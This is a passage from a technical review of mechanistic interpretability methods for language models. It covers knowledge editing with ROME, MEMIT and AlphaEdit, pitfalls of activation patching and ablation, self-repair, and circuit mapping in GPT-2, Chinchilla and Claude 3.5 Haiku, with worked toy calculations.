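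Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact because a change to one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. If any of these layers can take a new fact, a successful edit shows that the layer can store it but tells us little about where the old one was. Hase and colleagues see a difficulty with their own explanation, since rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, and one would therefore expect it to matter where information enters. They also credit tracing with a more modest success, because it picked out the subject's last token, where ROME does work best on average.

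### Random places can work as well

Hase and colleagues compared layers, which leaves open whether success at a much smaller site would be stronger evidence. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looking at truthfulness instead of a stored fact. They used Alpaca-7B, an early fine-tuned version of Llama, and questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

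The experiment began with an existing steering method, which trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, selects the 16 whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed direction to the output of those heads. Steering these 16 heads made the answers more truthful, while steering 16 randomly chosen heads worked much less well and often had no visible effect. This looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

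Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed direction with the best edit they could find. They trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers to make the model favour the true one, and they edited only the heads under test. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the attention output matrices throughout the model, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tested 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads matched the results of training throughout the model, though the probes had not ranked any of the five highly.

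The earlier difference between selected and random heads therefore came largely from the weak edit. The same activations were used to choose the heads and to compute the steering direction, so the direction suited heads with good probes. The selected heads still had a slight advantage when the model only had to rank fixed answers. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and it may be easier to induce from any part of the model than one particular fact would be. The experiment still shows that an editing result needs a control, because success at a chosen site is informative only if an equally well-optimised edit fails elsewhere.

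### A pathway the model was not using

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found a way that an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. They studied a finer version of activation patching that copies only the part of an activation lying along one direction.

To illustrate the problem, suppose an MLP has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) for the Colosseum and (−1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower. The first neuron distinguishes the landmarks, but W multiplies it by zero, so it can't affect the answer. The second is zero for both landmarks, but raising it to 1 would make later layers output "Rome." Copying either neuron's activation, or both, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run doesn't change the answer.

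Suppose we copy only the part of the Colosseum's activation that lies along the diagonal between the two neurons' axes. The Colosseum's position on that diagonal is 0.71 and the Eiffel Tower's is −0.71, so the copy adds (1, 1) to the Eiffel Tower's activation. The activation becomes (0, 1), and the model answers "Rome". The copy used the landmarks' difference on the first neuron, which has no influence on the answer, to change the second neuron, which does influence the answer but had the same value for both landmarks. An experimenter who saw only the changed answer would conclude that this MLP encodes the landmark's city. Makelov and colleagues call directions like the second neuron's dormant.

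They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to name Mary. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the MLP of layer 8 that appeared to carry the order of the names. Patching along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but only by 13.5 per cent once they removed the part of the direction that W maps to zero. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream cut the preference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5 per cent after a similar check. The illusion can occur without a trained MLP, since they also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

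An ordinary transformer has plenty of room for this. It has four times as many neurons as outputs, so W must map at least three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space to zero.

For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knows and patched single directions from the last token of one subject to the last token of the other. As before, this could change the answer, and the effect vanished once they removed the part of the direction that W ignores. They then proved that for every such patch, some rank-one change to W gives the same MLP output at the subject's last token. Unlike a patch, a weight edit acts on every token, so they also tested the edits directly and found that the model's predictions were almost the same as with the patches.

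This gives one concrete explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues. A rank-one edit can combine a direction that identifies the subject with an output that produces the new answer, in a layer that had no part in recalling the old answer. The proof shows only that such edits exist. Some successful ROME edits may well overwrite a stored association instead, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the changed answer alone.

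### When tracing and editing agree

In some models, the layers with the strongest tracing effect do tend to be the best ones to edit. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through the two diffusion models they had traced, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edit success did not follow the same curve. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers for their other experiments by measuring edit success directly.

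The 0.98 is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues because it comes from comparing averages across layers, as the original ROME experiments did. A layer can be a good place to edit on average even if the trace of an individual fact doesn't predict how well editing that fact will work.

Park and Jo also found that an edit at the right site can fail for reasons unrelated to storage. MEMIT's success rate in LLaDA fell from 92 per cent when the new answer was a single token to 27 per cent when it was four tokens. In Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 98 to 89 per cent. Park and Jo had optimised the edit for the first step of filling in the answer, when all of it is still blank. Revealing one correct token often made the rest of the answer go wrong. When they also optimised the edit on partly filled answers, using the same layers and update formula, success on four-token answers rose to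 73 per cent.

### What follows from a fact, and what should stay put

If a footballer changes clubs, their league and coach may change too, but their nationality doesn't. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether an edited model updates the related facts that should change and keeps those that shouldn't. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. After a ROME edit, the model updated 60.5 per cent of the related facts that should have changed. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, it lost 65.9 per cent, meaning it had answered them correctly before the edit but no longer did. MEMIT's figures were 58.2 and 65.9 per cent.

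Singh ran 100 edits and used a different scoring scheme, based on the text the models generate, so the scores are not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues. On GPT-J, ROME scored 0.131, against 0.074 with no edit. On Qwen2.5 7B it scored 0.145, slightly below the unedited model's 0.152. Retrieving the new fact and placing it in the prompt worked much better, scoring 0.396 on GPT-J and 0.438 on Qwen2.5 7B. The models could evidently work out more of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so their failures after an edit are not simply failures of reasoning.

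The way ROME works may explain the losses. In a GPT model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. When the subject comes first in the sentence, the key at its last token is the same whether the question is about the player's club or their nationality. A new value for that key replaces the MLP's contribution to every question about the player. ROME discourages this only by penalizing changes after a single prompt, "The player is a".

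Edits can also damage facts with different keys. Huang and colleagues found that edits broke more of the facts that should have stayed the same when those facts had keys close to the edited one. This is a correlation across naturally occurring facts, and they do not present it as a causal law. In the toy example, likewise, the key (1, 0) moved because it overlapped with k.

If an edit had replaced the model's only record of which club the player belongs to, we might expect answers that depend on the club to change too. They often don't, but this is only modest evidence against a single record, because the model may also have learned some of those answers separately.

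### Repeated edits and the AlphaEdit remedy

ROME and its successors perform much worse when applied repeatedly to the same model. Each update slightly changes the output for keys that overlap with the edited one. ROME also computes C only once, from ordinary text, so its formula does not protect facts inserted by earlier edits.

Singh found that after 25 successive ROME edits, GPT-2 XL had lost all the inserted facts and no longer preserved unrelated ones, with both scores at zero. ROME collapsed in the same way on GPT-J, but MEMIT kept both scores at 1.0 on that model at every checkpoint Singh recorded. Singh concludes that the collapse is specific to ROME, not a general property of weight editing.

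An earlier experiment on newer models suggests the opposite. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited medical knowledge into two Llama models and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested their general abilities. After 50 MEMIT edits, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 51.9 per cent to zero on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and from 77.9 per cent to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The edited Llama models produced strings of random punctuation. Chen and colleagues report that editing with ROME also caused a collapse. Qwen still scored 65.9 per cent on GSM8K after 50 MEMIT edits, but 1.1 per cent after 100.

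The studies differ in their models, facts and tests, so they don't isolate what makes MEMIT fail. The type of text that Chen and colleagues inserted is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the collapse occurred with short answers, reference passages and written explanations. MEMIT can keep working through repeated editing in one model and make another collapse within 50 edits. Its ability to insert hundreds of facts in one batch doesn't guarantee either outcome, because it solves for all the new pairs in a batch together, whereas each edit in a sequence starts from weights that earlier edits have changed.

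AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, tries to prevent the damage by restricting the directions in which an edit can act. It first collects keys for knowledge that should stay the same, then finds the directions orthogonal to all of them, their null space. A matrix P projects every update onto those directions, so the update multiplied by any protected key is zero. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give the formula as

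Δ = R Kᵀ P (Kₚ Kₚᵀ P + K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹

Here K holds the keys of the new facts, R the changes they need, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits, which the formula is also meant to preserve. The identity matrix I keeps the update small.

If the key (1, 0) in the toy example needs protection, the edit can use only the second neuron. If we also leave out the damping from I and require an exact match, the new matrix has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). It sends k = (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), as before, and leaves (1, 0) where it was. But it sends the unprotected key (0, 1) to (−0.75, 1.25), which is further from that key's original output than where the ROME edit would have sent it.

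In the medical experiments, AlphaEdit prevented the collapse. After 100 edits, Llama 3.1 8B still scored 48.4 per cent on TriviaQA and 76.5 per cent on GSM8K, close to its original results. But Llama lost 9.5 percentage points on medical questions from a separate general-knowledge benchmark, and Qwen lost 28.3. Park and colleagues point out that AlphaEdit constrains the update but not the choice of key and value, which can still carry features unrelated to the edit. Their own method, SUIT, removes features shared by many subjects from the key and limits the change in the value to two directions.

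Protecting other keys doesn't help with other facts about the same subject, because they share the key that the edit has to change. Huang and colleagues found that on RippleEdits, AlphaEdit updated 66.8 per cent of the related facts, more than ROME did, but broke 71.2 per cent of those that should have stayed the same.

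## Removing parts of a pretrained model

Model editing changes what a part of the model outputs, while ablation removes the part's contribution. If performance drops after ablation, the rest of the model depended on something in that part's output, but the drop doesn't show what the part computes.

In 2019, two groups found that translation models could lose many attention heads with little harm. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one head at a time in the encoder, the half of an English–French model that processes the source sentence. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the translation score significantly, and 4 of those improved it. But when they removed heads together from across the model, performance fell sharply once they had pruned more than about 20 per cent. In BERT, a text-classification model, the limit was about 40 per cent.

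In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model, which lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality out of 100, by only 0.15 points. Heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word, were the last to be removed. However, they kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed heads had done. The result therefore shows how few heads the model needs after retraining, which may be far fewer than it used before.

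### Where to zero a head and how to measure the loss

Code that is supposed to remove an attention head may remove something else. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which mixes them. The experimenter has to zero a head's output before this multiplication to ablate only that head. Huang audited an existing program and found that it zeroed a slice of the same size after the multiplication, which removed part of the heads' mixed output instead.

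Suppose a layer has two heads that output 2 and 1, and an output matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer multiplies (2, 1) by this matrix and adds the result, (3, 1), to the residual stream. Ablating the first head correctly means zeroing its output before the multiplication. The heads' outputs are then (0, 1), and the layer adds (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the multiplication makes the layer add (0, 1) instead, which removes part of each head's contribution and keeps the rest.

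Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using a copying task in which the model sees four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. The effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Results were similar for DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with six layers (r = 0.001, again with no shared heads).

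The choice of measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right and 0.0 per cent of a set of simple additions. No ablation can push accuracy below zero, so accuracy on the additions can't show which heads matter for them. When accuracy is near 100 per cent, an ablation can make the right answer less probable without changing the model's top choice.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units) on copying and −7.44 on addition. A log-probability of −0.83 is a probability of about 44 per cent. A drop of 0.4 nats would reduce that to about 29 per cent, and the right word could still be the most probable.

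### What the replacement adds

The replacement value can also cause damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement carries misleading information, or conflicts with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relied on the part's information about the current input.

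To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to search for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the ablated model's output and the normal output

Replacing a part's output with any constant deletes all its information about the input, so if zero does more damage than a*, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with the kind of John-and-Mary sentences that Makelov and colleagues used. For the median head or MLP layer, the damage from a* was 11.1 per cent of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that from mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that from resample ablation. So on this task, most of the damage these three methods measured for a typical part came from the replacement value. Resampling did more damage than the mean even though the model does produce the resampled values,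 perhaps because an activation from another sentence can carry that sentence's names.

Optimal ablation can also miss what a head contributes. If the head adds the same useful vector to every input, the search can choose that vector as the replacement, and the head will appear to do nothing. Mean ablation has the same problem, but zero ablation does not.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a different problem with zero ablation. Before computing logits, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a number S proportional to its length. A helpful head often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of a model where no attention head or MLP can respond to the change, this gives

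change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Here S′ is the divisor after the ablation, and the direct effect is the amount that the head's own output adds to the right token's logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. In the small model Pythia-160M, zeroing one such head sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been increasing it.

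Even when a replacement value is natural, the resulting overall state can be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues measured departures from the natural distribution in three common kinds of intervention. These departures are harmless when they don't affect what later layers compute, but they can also activate pathways that are normally inactive, as in the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described.

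### Self-repair

Some parts of a model have a large direct effect on its output, yet ablating them changes the output little. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated whole layers by resampling and recorded how the logit of the model's preferred token changed. In most layers, this total effect was smaller than the layer's direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation also disrupts later layers that use the missing output.

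In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer made a later one raise the preferred token's logit more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. One earlier explanation was dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might lead a model to develop backups. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause.

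Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. They roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair.

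A few MLP neurons often accounted for much of the remaining self-repair. In Llama 7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

Many of these neurons normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Ablating the head removes the input the neuron was responding to, so the neuron stops subtracting and the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula then gives 0.7 of self-repair, even though the neuron hasn't taken over the head's function.

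### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that in self-repair generally, the units that seem to compensate are active before any ablation and respond in proportion to the signal removed. Rushing and Nanda could not test for proportionality because deleting a part shows the response to only one amount of removed signal. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the strength of the signal in steps.

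Ahmad and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted, one true and one false. The models had to answer "true" or "false". In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on this answer. The researchers call these neurons the core, and they set the core's activation to chosen values while measuring later units.

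Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The dose produced by setting the neuron to v is

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

A dose of +1 leaves the activation at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner statement's value. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between those two values, where it no longer distinguishes the statements.

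Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 1. For the true statement, Δ is −6, and zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −1/3. For the false one, Δ is 6 and the dose is +1/3. The same ablation reverses the signal to a third of its original strength on the true statement, but leaves a third of it in place on the false one.

Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 1, the dose for this pair is 0. But a pair with the values 3 and 2 has a midpoint of 2.5 and a difference of −1 for the first statement. Setting the neuron to 1 gives a dose of −3, well past the partner's value. The smaller the difference within a pair, the more extreme the dose can be.

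Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later unit's contribution to the right verdict follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is fixed for each unit. The paper calls units with a negative slope, which oppose the core's signal, counterweights, and units with a positive slope, which pass it on, relays.

Suppose a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3 on both prompts (invented values). In a normal run it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the right verdict. Zeroing the core neuron from the example above changes the counterweight's contribution to +2 on the true statement and 0 on the false one. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the counterweight replaces the core neuron on some prompts and shuts off on others, even though it follows the same rule on both. Uneven doses could therefore explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found.

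Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 units that the core can influence, and fitted a line to each unit's responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights. They then tested the lines at doses of +1/2 and −1/2. The median error was within 9 per cent of a unit's response range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model.

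This is good evidence against the idea that units stay off until most of the signal is gone, but another smooth curve might fit just as well. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, and some zero and mean ablations fall in that range, so the line doesn't describe the effects of all ordinary ablations.

The evidence is also narrow, coming mainly from one task with the answer read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". The ratio of counterweights to relays may reflect that choice, and units without readable labels might behave differently. They also tested the John-and-Mary sentences in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all as counterweights.

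Parts of a model can also oppose each other when the model is intact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of adjacent layers' outputs in seven model families. In five of them, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). They also found that a layer's correction grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. But the pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads found there.

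*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the backup heads in the John-and-Mary task as dormant. Three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output, and the right name originally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three changes this lead by only 0.28 logits because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

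A component that is already active can look dormant. A counterweight with own = 3 and γ = −3 contributes nothing at a dose of +1, because the two terms cancel, but contributes 3 at a dose of 0. It would look dormant in a normal run and appear to switch on after an ablation, even though its output changes in proportion to the dose throughout. Gong and colleagues compared only two conditions, with the name movers present or removed, so their data can't distinguish an abrupt change from a proportional one.

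### Controls that make an ablation result defensible

Some of the largest effects among 144 heads will be large by chance, so an experimenter needs separate examples for choosing heads and for testing them. Huang chose five heads on 100 copying examples and measured their effects on another 100. Ablating them one at a time raised the loss by an average of 0.412 nats. The average was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of these 2,000 sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen heads.

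The comparison within layers matters because three of the five heads are in the first layer, where damage can affect all later computation. Those three can't be induction heads, which rely on an earlier layer. The model depends on them for copying, but they may not do the copying themselves.

Huang also tested whether the heads matter more for copying than for addition. In GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.139 nats, and random sets of heads gave a difference at least as large about 8 per cent of the time (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads chosen in DistilGPT2 did pass this test (p = 0.001). For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports an effect on copying, but not a larger effect on copying than on addition.

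All these runs used zero ablation, so unfamiliar activations may have caused part of the loss. The random heads were also zeroed, which controls for the damage that zeroing does to any head, but not for some heads being unusually sensitive to it. Repeating the test with mean or resampled values would help. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

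If removing a part has little effect, another part may be compensating, so a small effect needs a different check. Gong and colleagues removed the three name mover heads and ranked every other head by how much the effect of ablating it grew. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

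They then repeated the procedure with 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. The score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the recovered heads at their normal outputs, the right name's lead fell sharply. This confirms that the change in those heads had been preserving the behaviour.

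Even a well-controlled effect may change when another part changes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a part's measured effect includes its interactions with other parts, and that these grow with the distance between the normal activation and its replacement. Testing parts one at a time can miss such interactions altogether. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calculates how much this method misses in an idealised case where one part's output depends linearly on another's. If the model's output is a cubic polynomial in the two parts' activations, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching one part at a time can determine only 7 independent combinations of them. With five parts, there are 56 coefficients, and it can determine only 16 independent combinations.

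To address this, Kadu and colleagues measure a later part's effect twice, once with an earlier part normal and once with it changed, switching the later part between the same two outputs each time. They tested this on a name mover in GPT-2 small and an earlier head that steers it away from the repeated name. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. This result, which they treat as exploratory, suggests that a given name-mover output has about the same effect when the earlier head changes, although in a normal run that output would change too.

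## Mapping whole circuits in pretrained models

The name mover and the head that steers it away from the repeated name belong to one of the most closely studied circuits in any language model. A circuit is a set of model parts and the connections between them that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. To map one, researchers combine many single interventions and then test whether the parts together account for the behaviour.

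In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the circuit GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence mentions John and Mary, then repeats "John", and the model has to supply "Mary". They tested the model on 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. It gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A person could solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the model's attention heads do much the same.

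### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, so a large effect doesn't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through another head. Path patching changes only one connection at a time.

Suppose head A outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on an altered one, head B outputs twice whatever A outputs, and the logit is the sum of the two outputs, which is 1 + 2 = 3 on the original prompt. Patching A in the ordinary way lowers the logit to 0. If we patch only the direct route from A to the logit, B stays at 2 and the logit falls to 2. If we patch only the route through B, A still contributes 1, B falls to 0 and the logit falls to 1. The total effect of 3 is therefore the sum of a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 2.

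In GPT-2 the procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Do the same for an altered prompt, in which three unrelated names replace the original ones.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its altered value and all other heads frozen at their original values. Record what the receiver would compute. The receiver can be another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream.
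4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the right name's lead.

The MLPs are free to respond in the third run, so a route that passes through an MLP counts as direct.

### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and asked which heads affect them directly. They then asked which heads affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

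| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by matching the repeated pattern |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
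| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues tested the proposed roles separately. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

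The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts that changed one kind of information and kept the other. The right name's lead roughly followed

lead ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if the information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is unrelated. The average error was 7 per cent of the normal lead. These heads therefore work mainly by indicating where the first "John" stands. The induction heads help to supply that position, which is a different job from continuing a repeated pattern, so a head's usual role is only a rough guide to what it does in a given task.

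Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the lead fell by only 5 per cent, an early case of self-repair.

### Does the map account for the behaviour?

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same template but unrelated names. The circuit's 26 heads then kept 87 per cent of the original lead.

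Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them, either one passes the test alone. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the whole model M and compares the leads F that remain:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example with two identical circuits, if K is the one the researcher found, removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it fails while the model still works. For GPT-2 small, the difference was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search that built K head by head to make the difference as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead. The circuit and the model can therefore behave very differently once certain heads are removed. Most of the sets the search found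 combined heads from several classes in no interpretable way.

The third test, minimality, checks whether every head matters. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes it important. Once those were removed, removing the head itself always changed the lead by at least 1 per cent of its original value, which is a low bar.

A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, among other heads, was about as faithful as the full one. Removing heads at random showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the adversarial search found equally large gaps in both. Quite different lists of heads can therefore have high faithfulness scores.

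The map led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

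They also left the MLPs running throughout. The model can't do the task when every MLP after the first layer is ablated, so the 26 heads account for how attention routes the names, but part of the computation remains unmapped.

### Approximating thousands of patches

GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120, plus 80 MLPs, and an experimenter may want to test each of them at every token. Activation patching needs a separate run for each test. Attribution patching instead estimates them all from the gradient of the output measure M:

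effect of patching a part ≈ (new activation − old activation) · ∂M/∂activation

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients for every component at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that it beat the other fast methods they tried, but that two kinds of failure caused it to miss components with a real effect.

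A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and a patch can make a large one. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e^−s). At s = 5, the weight is 0.993 and the slope is only 0.0066. If a patch changes s to −5, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.066, but it actually falls by 0.987. An experimenter who used gradient estimates to choose parts for closer study would probably overlook this head.

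Kramár and colleagues added two corrections and a way to bound the probability that the method still misses important parts. Another variant, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the example, the average slope between 5 and −5 is 0.0987, and multiplying it by the change of −10 gives the right answer. EAP-IG requires one gradient calculation per point.

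### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to that answer's letter. Smaller models in the family can't do this. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26 per cent, about chance, when it had to give the letter, but 32 per cent when scored on the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68 and 65 per cent respectively.

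They found the last stage of the circuit without patching each part. Once the normalisation factor is fixed, the final logits are a sum of contributions, so they could measure from a single run how much each head and MLP adds directly to the correct letter's logit, relative to the average for the four letters. Over 128 prompts, 45 of the 5,200 parts (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 together from a prompt with a different answer recovered almost all of the model's performance on that answer.

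A part's direct contribution is a poor guide to its total effect. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 parts one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not explain why. One head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than expected from its direct contribution, because it passes information about the right answer to later heads.

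Those later "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. On ordinary questions, Lieberum and colleagues could compress each head's queries, keys and values to three dimensions without loss of performance. The compressed queries and keys seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "second item". This explanation held only partly when they replaced A to D with random letters. The techniques for finding the heads worked at 70 billion parameters, but the study did not fully explain what the heads compute.

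### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A head or an MLP can take part in many unrelated behaviours, so a map made of these parts may be too coarse. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that maps smaller units called features, which often respond to a recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024.

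The method begins by training a replacement for the model's MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer l, it reads the residual stream x and computes feature activations f:

f(l) = JumpReLU(W x(l))

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The transcoder then predicts the output of the MLP in layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

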